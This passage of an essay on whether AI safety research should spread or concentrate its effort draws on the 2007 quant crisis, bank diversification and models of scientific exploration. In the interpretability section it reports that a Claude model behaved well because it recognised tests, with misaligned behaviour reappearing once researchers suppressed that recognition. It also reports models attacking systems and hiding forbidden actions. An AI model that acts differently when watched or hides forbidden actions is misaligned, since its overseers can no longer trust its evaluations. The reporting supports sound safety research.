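| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
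| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund that borrowed heavily and kept its positions all week would have lost only 1.72 per cent, adding up the daily returns, while one that sold everything at Thursday's close would have lost about a quarter of its capital. The rebound is also the best evidence that the models had not suddenly stopped working, since a permanent change in the market would probably have affected prices for longer.

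In a second paper with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to examine the timing more closely. They found signs that the selling had begun in July and continued until the end of the year. The heaviest early selling seems to have lasted from the market's opening on Monday 6 August until about 1 p.m. From 8 August, traders who normally buy when others need to sell also appear to have pulled back, which made each forced sale more damaging.

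Both papers rely on simulations and other indirect evidence, and both warn readers to be sceptical. In 2007 Khandani and Lo assumed that some people in the industry knew exactly what had happened. A year later they thought even those directly involved may not have understood what was happening around them.

### Why traders could not see the crowd

The economist Jeremy Stein examined crowding among sophisticated investors in his 2009 presidential address to the American Finance Association. One problem is that traders can't see how many others are using the same strategy, so they can't judge how much profit is left in it.

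Suppose a share is worth $110 but sells for $100, and each fund that buys it raises the price by $1. If four funds buy, the next one can still gain about $6. If 15 buy, the share costs $115 and is overpriced. A fund that knows the share is worth $110 can stop buying at that price. But a fund that buys whatever has recently risen has no estimate of the share's value, and it may take the other funds' purchases as a reason to buy more.

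The second problem is that a fund deciding how much to borrow considers its own risk but has little reason to consider the losses its forced sales would cause other funds. Stein therefore suggested reconsidering how much capital such investors must hold, according to Kobal's (2010) summary in *Presidential Address*.

Quantitative funds could easily reach similar positions without copying each other. Khandani and Lo point out that fund managers tested ideas on the same historical data and often used the same commercial software to measure risk. A fund with shares in several hundred companies looked well diversified to its own managers, even if many other funds had chosen their shares for the same reasons.

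Similar positions don't always lead to a crisis, though. In August 1998 Russia's default caused huge losses at Long-Term Capital Management and other hedge funds that traded bonds, but the simulated share strategy showed no sign of stress. Khandani and Lo suggest that less money was in such strategies then, that funds borrowed less, and that fewer firms held both bonds and shares. By 2007 the strategy was more crowded and more exposed to trouble in other markets.

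### Safer banks and a more dangerous system

A bank can reduce its own risk by spreading its investments across several assets. But if other banks choose the same mixture, one bad year can make them all fail at once. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that diversification can make each bank less likely to fail while making a systemic crisis more likely.

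Suppose two banks each have $100 million to invest. Each bank will fail if it loses more than $25 million. They can invest in two assets, X and Y. In any year, $100 million in either asset has a 10 per cent chance of losing $40 million and a 2 per cent chance of losing $80 million. The losses on X and Y are unrelated.

If one bank buys only X and the other buys only Y, each has a 12 per cent chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 0.12 × 0.12, or about 1.4 per cent.

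Now suppose each bank puts half its money in X and half in Y. A moderate loss on one asset costs each bank only $20 million, so both survive. But a severe loss on either asset costs each bank at least $40 million, so both fail. Moderate losses on both assets have the same effect. The chance of at least one severe loss is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96 per cent, and the chance of two moderate losses is 0.1² = 1 per cent, so the chance that both banks fail is 4.96 per cent.

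| | One bank in X, one in Y | Both banks half in X, half in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 12% | 5.0% |
| Chance that both fail | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.24 | 0.10 |

An even split between X and Y makes each bank as safe as any mixture could, so both have good reason to choose it. Society may prefer it too if two failures at once are only twice as bad as one. But if a joint failure adds a cost more than four times that of a single failure, society is better off with the specialised banks. Wagner similarly found that full diversification stops being best once a systemic crisis has costs beyond those of the individual failures.

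Regulators face a difficulty because each bank's best choice may not be best for the system. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale et al., 2011) studies this conflict when regulators care more about preventing several banks from failing at once.

The total amount invested in X and Y is the same in both arrangements, but they differ in whether a loss on one asset can destroy a bank that also holds the other. This limits what the example implies for AI safety. If ten organisations each do half research and half policy, the field has as much of both as it would if five did only research and five did only policy. The mixture becomes dangerous when trouble in one half of an organisation can bring down the other, for instance if a political fight makes a group lose the grants that pay its researchers. Separate organisations would then protect the research, although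 each would have less to fall back on if its own strategy failed.

### How far the analogy goes

Each step of the August 2007 losses has a rough equivalent in AI safety.

| Quantitative funds | AI safety organisations |
|---|---|
| Many funds hold similar shares | Many groups pursue the same research agenda |
| Funds keep their positions secret | Groups rarely announce unfinished or failed projects |
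| Lenders require a fund to reduce its positions | A funder withdraws or declines to renew a grant |
| The fund sells before prices recover | The group loses its staff before the research pays off |

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was probably the closest the field has come to a forced exit of this kind. FTX's charitable fund stopped paying, and some grantees had to return money. The research did not cause this, just as the quantitative funds' shares had nothing to do with sub-prime mortgages. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, had received $6.6 million from the fund in July 2022. But it also received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year, so it was less exposed than a group with only one funder.

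A research group whose plan lasts much longer than its funding is like a trader who has borrowed too much. A group with a ten-year agenda and a one-year grant has to persuade its funder to renew nine times before it finishes. One disappointing year could end the work, even if the agenda would eventually have succeeded.

The analogy between crowded trades and crowded research is weakest on prices. A fund's sale immediately lowers the value of the same shares held by other funds, but a laboratory's decision to abandon a research topic doesn't make anyone else's results less true. The remaining researchers may even find it easier to make new discoveries. They could still suffer if funders saw the departure as a bad sign for the whole topic, or if too few people remained to maintain shared tools, but this would normally take months or years, and researchers with secure funding could ignore it.

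The lack of a price also makes mistakes harder to correct. Khandani and Lo suggest that new investors may have helped end the 2007 losses by spotting shares that had become too cheap. Researchers have no similar signal that an abandoned topic has become undervalued. A joint exit from a research topic will usually be slower than one from a crowded trade, but it may also last much longer.

Failures are also more useful in research than in finance, provided that groups publish them. A fund that discovers a trade is overcrowded has a strong incentive to exit quietly before others find out. A research group that publishes a failed experiment saves other groups from repeating it, and the data and methods can outlast the group. But a written method is a poor substitute for a team that knows how to use it, as MIRI's loss of its agent foundations researchers showed.

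### Was interpretability crowded?

Interpretability is a good test of the analogy because it grew quickly and then two leading teams changed direction. Wiblin, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The number of preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, according to one keyword count.

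Growth on this scale doesn't prove crowding. The number of interpretability papers grew by about 76 per cent a year on average, while AI safety preprints as a whole grew by about 107 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. The two counts use different search terms, but they provide no evidence that interpretability was taking over the field's published research. A better test of crowding is whether additional work was still worth doing, and the best evidence on that concerns one popular method.

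The method was the *sparse autoencoder*. A language model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and each number may help represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite the list as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each pattern would match a concept a person could recognise, which would make almost all other interpretability work easier. They often judged a sparse autoencoder by how few patterns it needed and how accurately those patterns reproduced the original activity.

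Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) why they had become disappointed with the method. They and others had found designs that scored better on accuracy, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough to make a sparse autoencoder useful. Perfect accuracy seemed unrealistic, and the remaining errors showed no sign of going away.

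The team learned much more by trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few recognisable patterns would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at "unlearning", or removing particular knowledge from a model. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal or its internal record of whether it can recall facts about a person.

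A case at Anthropic gave an especially clear comparison between sparse autoencoders and a simpler method. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition and subtracted it. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8 per cent of the time. The team got the best version of the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them. Nanda used this case to open *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the DeepMind team published its new approach.

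The DeepMind team stopped trying to explain completely how a model works. It now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on current models that would show progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda and colleagues still describe complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several. Their advice is about where an additional researcher would do the most good.

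Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year later. It had long focused on fully explaining how models work, but on 3 December Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now favoured research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so their writing may reveal less about what they are doing. Another was that Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to investigate why.

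Most of this looks like ordinary learning. Sparse autoencoders would have done badly at the same practical tasks even if only one laboratory had studied them, so the number of researchers cannot explain the results. The two teams also changed direction a year apart, and neither described a funder or lender forcing the change. Their researchers could apply many of the same skills to new problems.

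The exit has not destroyed much knowledge either. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. Other researchers have returned to the even older approach of studying a model's individual neurons, which many had given up on because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that carefully chosen neurons could detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons could also be used to change a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Returning to an idea like this is much easier than returning to a trade, because researchers don't have to buy back something they sold.

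There was some crowding, however. The DeepMind team decided that sparse autoencoders did not seem "useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". The team was criticizing how much effort went into the method as well as how well it worked. Many groups were improving the same accuracy scores without knowing how much an improvement mattered in practice, much like funds that buy a rising share without estimating its value. Adding more groups could not correct this mistake while they all used the same scores. Earlier practical tests might have led some of them to try something else.

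The new approach could also lead researchers into a shared mistake. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging interpretability by practical results favours whatever beats simpler methods, even if it adds little understanding. Nanda and colleagues recognise a similar danger. For example, a lie detector that detects only when a model openly decides to lie could score very well on a test and still miss strategic deception. They recommend checking regularly whether a task still measures what matters, but this is difficult if the most important failures will appear only in future models.

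Complete reverse-engineering is not yet a neglected topic. Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* estimates that it had the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers in 2025, compared with 30 to 60 for the pragmatic approach. But these figures predate Anthropic's announcement, and the review's *Reverse engineering* entry names Chris Olah, who helped found the field and works at Anthropic. If most of Anthropic's researchers have since moved to work that produces results sooner, the remaining effort on full explanations may already be much smaller.

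## When should a field spread its effort, and when should it concentrate?

Each researcher who stops trying to explain AI models completely may have good reasons, but the field could still end up with too few people working on the problem. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued more generally in 1990 that if every scientist picks the method that looks most promising, the scientific community can do worse than if some of them use a method they all consider inferior.

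### Ten teams and two methods

Suppose ten teams are trying to solve the same problem. There is a 70 per cent chance that method A can work at all and a 40 per cent chance that method B can, and the two are independent. If a method can work, each team that uses it has a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem. A team therefore has a 35 per cent chance of success with A and 20 per cent with B, so all ten choose A.

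Extra teams on A bring *diminishing returns*, meaning that each adds less than the one before. The first team adds 35 percentage points to the chance that somebody succeeds, the second adds 17.5, and the tenth adds less than 0.1. If A cannot work, all ten teams fail.

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that at least one team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 69.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 75.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 80.6% |
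| 5 | 5 | 80.3% |
| 0 | 10 | 40.0% |

Kitcher, and later Michael Strevens (2003), argued that scientists' desire for credit can help divide them between methods. Most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, which is a reason to avoid a crowded method. Suppose the first team to solve the problem gets all the credit, and every successful team is equally likely to be first. With all ten teams on A, each has a 7.0 per cent chance of the credit. A team that moved to B would have an 8.8 per cent chance, because it would have no rivals if A failed. A second team would then have a 7.3 per cent chance if it moved and 7.5 per cent if it stayed, so it would stay.

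In this example, competition for credit achieves a little over half of the possible improvement. It would probably achieve less in AI safety, where nobody may ever know which team prevented a disaster.

### When everyone stops testing the better option

The ten teams knew how promising each method was, but the scientists in Kevin Zollman's 2007 and 2010 models are still finding out. As Wu and O'Connor (2022) explain in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, each scientist chooses whichever option currently looks better and observes how well it does. Scientists then use their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with to revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, and choose again. The scientists don't hide evidence or worry about reputation.

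Suppose three laboratories can use an old method that succeeds half the time or a new one that succeeds either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. They use the new method only if they think 60 per cent is the more likely rate. Each success with the new method multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The true rate is 60 per cent, but only 13 of the first 30 trials succeed.

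| Laboratory | Initial belief that the new method is better | Successes in ten trials | Belief after seeing its own results | Belief after seeing all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 2 | 10% | 19% |
| Second | 65% | 5 | 65% | 27% |
| Third | 75% | 6 | 87% | 37% |

If the laboratories share everything, all three go back to the old method and get no more evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If each sees only its own results, the second and third keep testing the new method and may eventually collect enough evidence to persuade the first.

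Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In the early twentieth century, scientists disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused ulcers. A flawed but influential study in 1954 convinced them that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the acid theory prevailed until Warren and Marshall challenged it in 1983.

This is not an informational cascade, since the three laboratories had already shared all their evidence. They went wrong because they stopped producing it.

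*Transient diversity* is a period in which a community tries several options long enough to learn their merits before settling on one. Wu and O'Connor compare several factors that can prolong it.

| What prolongs exploration | How it works | Wu and O'Connor's view |
|---|---|---|
| Less communication | A misleading result reaches fewer people | Usually too costly |
| Stubbornness or mild confirmation bias | People keep testing an option after bad results | Risky to encourage |
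| Distrust between groups | Each group learns less from the other | Not worth promoting, though a more varied membership is |
| Companies that keep results secret | Outsiders have less evidence and explore for longer | Require companies to share, perhaps after a delay |
| Ignoring marginalised researchers | The dominant group has less evidence and explores for longer | Unjust, so strengthen those researchers' voices instead |
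| Grants for less promising options | A funder pays somebody to keep testing them | Promising |

Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders put most of their money into the leading options and reserve smaller amounts for the others. Long-term grants could protect laboratories that study unpopular theories, and extra pay could compensate researchers for the greater risk of finding nothing. Where experts disagree about which projects are best, a funder could reject the clearly weak ones and choose among the rest by lottery.

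They also point out that this is easier in a field with one or a few main funders. Coefficient Giving can do this for AI safety, but a gap its staff overlook could last for years.

Short periods of isolation can be useful too. When scientists produced images of a black hole with the Event Horizon Telescope, four teams worked separately with different methods and compared their pictures only at the end. Because the teams had worked separately, the scientists could be more confident that the pictures were not similar merely because one team had passed an error on to the others. Evaluators could likewise estimate a new AI model's abilities separately before discussing them.

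### Why "better" can beat "best"

In Zollman's models the options are fixed in advance, but a research approach can improve as people work on it. Suppose three approaches currently score 40, 50 and 60 out of 100. With some work, the one that scores 50 could reach 90, while the one that scores 60 could only reach 70. If everyone adopts the approach that scores highest now, they all end up at 70. If a few people switch from the lowest-scoring approach to the middle one instead, they may find out how to raise it to 90, and the others can then adopt it.

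*Better than Best* (Wu 2023) simulated this with communities of 100 agents. Each approach was a string of 20 zeros and ones, which allows more than a million combinations, and its score depended on how well the digits worked together. Agents tried to improve their approach by changing one digit at a time, and at intervals they could also copy a colleague. In one community they copied the best approach they could see, and in the other they copied a randomly chosen approach that was better than their own.

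The second community was slower to agree but usually ended with a higher score. This advantage was reliable as long as agents did not copy one another every round, because they needed time to improve an approach before abandoning it. This rule is more practical than asking scientists to talk less or to persist with an option they think is worse, since nobody ever moves to an approach that scores lower than their own.

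Wu also mixed the two kinds of agent. Both kinds reached the same final score, but those that copied the best approach did better early on, while the others did most of the exploring. An AI safety organisation could likewise join the leading strategy and rely on others to find its replacement, but if every organisation did this, none would be looking for a replacement.

Experiments with people give less consistent results than the simulations. In 2016 Derex and Boyd asked teams of six to develop technologies by building on earlier discoveries. Teams in which everyone saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. But Mason and Watts found in 2012 that less connected groups generally did worse at solving problems.

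### What disagreement costs

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor challenged Zollman's conclusion in 2017, finding that less communication helps only in a narrow range of hard problems. When one option is clearly better, nearly every community finds it. In the three-laboratory example, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the first 30 trials will put all three laboratories off the new method. If the method's possible success rates were 80 and 20 per cent instead, the chance would be less than 1 in 10,000, and keeping results private would only slow everyone down.

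Isolation keeps useful results from a community as well as misleading ones. This does more harm on hard problems, where good evidence is scarce. The first laboratory in the example would go on using the worse method even while its neighbours gathered evidence against it. The delay would matter little in a field with decades to spare, but an AI safety group with three years may not have time to spend two of them on the worse method.

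In many of these models, people also split into camps that never agree if they learn too little from one another. Companies can exploit this. Tobacco firms funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. An AI company that wanted to delay regulation could fund only researchers who doubted that its products were dangerous.

### When it pays to concentrate

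The argument for a split depends on the first team on method B being able to achieve something by itself. It can't if the method has a *critical mass*, an amount of effort below which it achieves little. Suppose a method has no chance of success with fewer than six teams. The best split in the earlier example was six teams on A and four on B, but the four now achieve nothing, and the overall chance of success falls from 80.6 to 68.9 per cent. Putting all ten teams on A is slightly better, at 69.9 per cent.

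With 20 teams, the field could put ten on each method and have an 82 per cent chance. A field that was right to concentrate when it was small may therefore need to spread out as it grows. AI safety has grown enough since 2022 that it can probably pursue some strategies that would once have taken too large a share of its staff.

Economies of scale favour concentration as well. An institute that tests unreleased AI models has to negotiate access to them, secure its computers and hire lawyers before it can test anything. Splitting the work among ten small institutes would mean doing all this ten times. Concentration also helps a field move many people quickly during a short political opening, such as the one in 2023. An organisation that spends two years comparing ways to use an opening may miss it.

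Some kinds of work are useful only in combination. A reliable way to control dangerous AI systems would do little good if companies could ignore it, and companies couldn't comply with a law requiring such control if nobody knew how to achieve it. If failure in either would defeat the whole effort, they are parts of one strategy, even if the people working on them have different specialties. The field still needs another strategy that could work without them.

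### Should AI safety have one central plan?

In a forum post, a newcomer to AI safety with a background in business strategy argues that the field needs a single plan that anyone can find and understand. The newcomer had asked roughly 30 people at a conference what the field's overall plan was and found no consensus. The post's author suggests testing any project by asking whether its complete success would make AI safe. For most projects the answer is no, because somebody would still have to make every developer in the world use the solution.

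ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* criticises evaluations because a company can ignore the results. ControlAI thinks many plans leave the hardest part to someone else, and if every organisation does this, nobody deals with it. BlueDot Impact has called for better coordination across the field.

The forum post proposes a short public document, with more detail underneath, that people would revise as they found better ideas. Ideally, critics would have to offer an alternative along with their objections. The author argues that even a bad plan would be useful because its gaps would show people where to work. In the author's invented example, a plan reveals that less than 5 per cent of the field is working on enforcement when about a third should be.

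The author accepts that if a central plan rested on a wrong assumption, the whole field might follow it and neglect better options. A detailed plan could also help people evade its safeguards, and researchers could not easily retrain each time it changed. The author replies that a plan can allow for these problems, for example by reserving resources for alternatives. If the best approach for now is to try many things, that can be the plan. BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan* similarly asks whether a plan has backup approaches in case its main assumptions fail.

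This reply makes the proposal safer but much weaker, because a plan that tells people to try many things gives them little guidance about which ones. The author also wants forum users to settle disagreements by voting, but if most voters have read the same forecasts and follow the same few thinkers, hundreds of votes may contain only a handful of independent judgements. One reader looked at an existing website for AI safety plans and found only one plan with a positive score, which suggests that people are more willing to criticise plans than to improve them.

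The strongest argument for a central plan is that it would help find gaps, but finding gaps does not require everyone to agree on a strategy. Organisations that disagree about timelines could still keep a shared list of what each strategy needs and who is working on it. A funder could see from the list, for example, that nobody was working on enforcement. Deciding how to divide the field's money among the items is much harder, because somebody has to rank them.

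### How well can anyone rank research proposals?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI models judge safety research, and also measured how much human researchers agree. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for experiments. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of the ten, who scored it separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

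Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion did not increase overall agreement, which was 49 per cent afterwards. But when researchers said they were strongly confident after a discussion, others who had not taken part agreed with them 68 per cent of the time. These confident judgements made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

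Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these judgements 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, and the others did about as well as chance. The models often put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

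A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals on their own, or about six minutes per proposal, and a grantmaker would normally spend longer on a large grant. Their agreement also doesn't show that their scores were accurate, because nobody carried out the proposals.

Even so, the results are a reason not to let a few experts choose one research agenda for everybody. If four experienced researchers' rankings of proposals are almost uncorrelated, the agenda that wins may depend mainly on who does the choosing. But low agreement is only a weak argument for spreading effort. The researchers may have disagreed because the proposals were about equally good, in which case the field would lose little by picking a few and supporting them properly.

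There is little evidence so far that AI is a good source of ideas that human researchers have missed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with papers that researchers in the same areas later published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions people were pursuing than at working out concrete ways to pursue them. Experts who did not know which work came from AI gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper. These experts may share their community's blind spots, but their ratings are not evidence that the agents had found neglected opportunities.

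### Preparing for several dates at once

The choice between spreading and concentrating also applies to timelines. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that people should stop picking a side between short and long timelines, because experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and would at least double the speed of scientific progress. Ord's median date for it was 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years away.

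Ord divides one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by American presidential term to show how much uncertainty a single date leaves out. In that forecast, transformative AI had a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. A field that planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared in almost two thirds of cases. By 2035, different companies might be leading, unemployment might be high or China might be ahead in computer chips, so plans that depend on today's politics could be useless.

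Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect and puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at one in five. A new book would therefore keep about 80 per cent of the value it would have without a deadline. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to have much effect, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. Organisations, research fields and social movements also take years to build, and they can keep growing afterwards.

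These figures date from March 2026, before METR's November report led several forecasters to expect much faster progress. If the chance of transformative AI within five years were 60 per cent, the book would keep only 40 per cent of its value. The field should then put a smaller share of its effort into slow projects, though the case for a broad range would still hold.

In a reply, Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Greenblatt put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years at 50 per cent. Greenblatt also argued that work for short timelines has more leverage because fewer people are doing it, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. Greenblatt expected this work to stay useful if AI took longer, and work that assumes long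 timelines to be less useful if AI came soon.

Whether to spread or concentrate effort depends heavily on how much of the work done for one AI timeline would still be useful under another. For example, a fast project might do 10 units of good if advanced AI arrives soon and 6 if it arrives later, while a slow project might do none if it arrives soon and 10 if it arrives later.

| | Expected good if there is a 20% chance that AI arrives soon | Expected good if there is a 50% chance |
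|---|---|---|
| Fast project | 6.8 | 8 |
| Slow project | 8 | 5 |

The slow project is better if the chance of AI arriving soon is 20 per cent, and the fast one is better if it is 50 per cent. But if the fast project were useless when AI arrived later, the two would be equally good at 50 per cent. Because of diminishing returns, even at 50 per cent there could be so many people working on fast projects that one more would do less than 5 units of good, and the next person would then do more good by starting a slow one.

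Greenblatt's claim about transfer is more convincing for some kinds of work than others. A method for monitoring AI agents may remain useful for years, but advice to a particular president's staff probably will not. A reader also doubted that planning for short timelines does little harm if AI takes longer, because AI companies use the same reasoning to justify building more powerful models.

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* sorts strategies by when they can be useful. Policy work inside AI companies can matter even if very little time is left, and work on US government policy is useful on almost any timeline. Policy work in China and in medium-sized powers matters more if AI takes longer, as does training new people.

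Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, adds that the answer depends on the problem and on what someone has to offer. It concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. It recommends that researchers who can start immediately focus on the early part of that range and funders on the later part, because large sums take time to spend well. Efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, probably have the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away.

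One reason is that preventing a takeover does more good if the future that follows is better. Forethought estimates that this future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because a sudden arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the earlier case. These estimates depend on guesses about politics decades ahead, so the exact percentages deserve little trust.

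Ord suspects that people in AI safety have gone beyond hedging against short timelines and are now betting on them, but admits that it is hard to see everything the field is doing. One reader of the essay disagreed, arguing that much research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be plenty of time, and that almost none of it explains how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. Both could be right about different parts of the field, since technical groups may be in more of a hurry than people who study the long-term effects of AI on society.

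In July, Ord told Wiblin that work for short timelines has special advantages, but rejected the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. Ord would prefer people to specialise, with some preparing for AI to arrive next year and others for it to arrive after 2040. It is unclear who would volunteer for the later date, because a person who puts the chance of a very early arrival at 50 per cent has good reason to choose a fast project. Everyone else who has read the same forecasts has the same reason, just as all ten teams had good reason to choose method A.

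## Should organisations switch at the same threshold or at different ones?

Organisations that read the same forecasts and require the same amount of evidence before switching strategy will switch together. To prevent this, they could form different forecasts or set different thresholds. Different thresholds are easier to arrange, because nobody has to adopt a forecast they think is wrong.

### Three ways to set thresholds

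In the benchmark example, ten organisations all planned to switch at 50 per cent without having discussed it. This could easily happen in practice, since "more likely than not" is a natural place to draw the line. The organisations could instead agree on one threshold, or agree to use different ones.

If all ten organisations share an estimate, they will switch at the same moment whether they agreed on a common threshold or arrived at it by accident. But to reach an agreement, they would have to discuss what counts as evidence and who checks whether a benchmark's questions have leaked. They would also know in advance that everyone was leaving, and could arrange for someone to maintain the old data and tools. If their thresholds match by accident, each leader may assume that the other nine will continue the old research.

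Accidental agreement on a threshold does less harm if the organisations' estimates differ. Suppose ten organisations all switch at 50 per cent, and their estimates average 60 per cent, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each organisation then has an 84 per cent chance of switching, but the chance that all ten switch is only 18 per cent. If the average is 90 per cent, all ten are almost certain to switch. Organisations that take their estimate from the same source will also make the same choice, whatever that estimate is. Forecasts of advanced AI share so much evidence that differences between them offer little protection.

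With staggered thresholds, the ten organisations might switch at 5 per cent, 15 per cent and so on up to 95 per cent. Half of them would switch earlier than with a shared threshold of 50 per cent, and half later. By the time the estimate reaches 30 per cent, three have already switched. If the new strategy proves right, those three will have experience to pass on to the organisations that switch later.

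Staggering thresholds also prevents some pointless reversals. If the estimate rises from 48 to 52 per cent and then falls to 47, ten organisations with a threshold of 50 per cent all switch and then switch back. With the staggered thresholds, none of the organisations switches, because no threshold lies between 45 and 55 per cent.

### How much of the field should move?

The model below is an original illustration, not a published result. It assumes that exactly one of two strategies, an old one and a new one, is right. The new strategy is right with probability p and receives a share x of the field's effort. Effort on the wrong strategy achieves nothing, and effort on the right one has diminishing returns.

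Suppose first that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. The expected benefit is

p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x).

Suppose the new strategy has probability p of being right and a share x of the field works on it. Moving a little more effort to it gains p/x per unit and loses (1 − p)/(1 − x). The gain and loss are equal when x = p, so if the new strategy has a 70 per cent chance of being right, 70 per cent of the field should work on it. If organisations' thresholds for switching are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 70 per cent of them are below 0.7, which produces this split without anyone having to calculate it.

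Logarithmic returns are an extreme assumption, though. As effort on the right strategy approaches zero, the benefit falls without limit, so the model treats abandoning either strategy as infinitely bad. A more general version lets the value of the next unit of effort be proportional to x^(−h), where h measures how fast returns diminish. If h is 1, returns are logarithmic, and doubling the effort halves the value of the next unit. If h is ½, the benefit grows with the square root of effort, and doubling the effort cuts the value of the next unit by only 29 per cent. The same balancing of gain and loss gives

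x/(1 − x) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/h).

The table shows the best share of effort to put into the new strategy.

| Speed of diminishing returns | 60% chance that the new strategy is right | 75% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 2 | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| h = 1 (logarithmic) | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| h = ½ (square root) | 69% | 90% | 99% |
| h = ¼ | 84% | 99% | almost 100% |
| h close to 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

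When h is close to 0, the hundredth researcher adds almost as much as the first, so the field should put everything into whichever strategy is more likely to be right. A shared threshold of 50 per cent is then the best rule. The faster returns diminish, the more the field gains from spreading thresholds out. Nobody has measured h for any kind of AI safety work, so the model can only show how the answer depends on it.

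### Ten organisations with an estimate of 90 per cent

Suppose the benefit is the square root of the share of organisations working on the right strategy, so it is 1 if all ten are and about 0.316 if only one is. New evidence raises their shared estimate that a new strategy is the right one to 90 per cent. All ten switch if they share a threshold of 50 per cent, and nine switch if their thresholds are spaced evenly from 5 to 95 per cent.

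| | All ten switch | Nine switch |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the new strategy is right | 1.000 | 0.949 |
| Benefit if the old strategy is right | 0 | 0.316 |
| Expected benefit if 90% is the correct probability | 0.900 | 0.885 |
| Expected benefit if the correct probability is 50% | 0.500 | 0.632 |

The correct probability here means the estimate the organisations would have reached without a mistake in their evidence or model. For example, they might have estimated 50 per cent if they had known that the benchmark's questions had leaked.

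If one organisation keeps the old strategy while the others switch, the field loses 0.051 if the new strategy is right and gains 0.316 if the old one is. If the new strategy has a 90 per cent chance of being right, keeping one organisation behind brings an expected loss of 0.015. If that chance is 50 per cent, it brings an expected gain of 0.132. Staggering is therefore better when there is more than about a 10 per cent chance that the correct figure is 50 per cent rather than 90 per cent.

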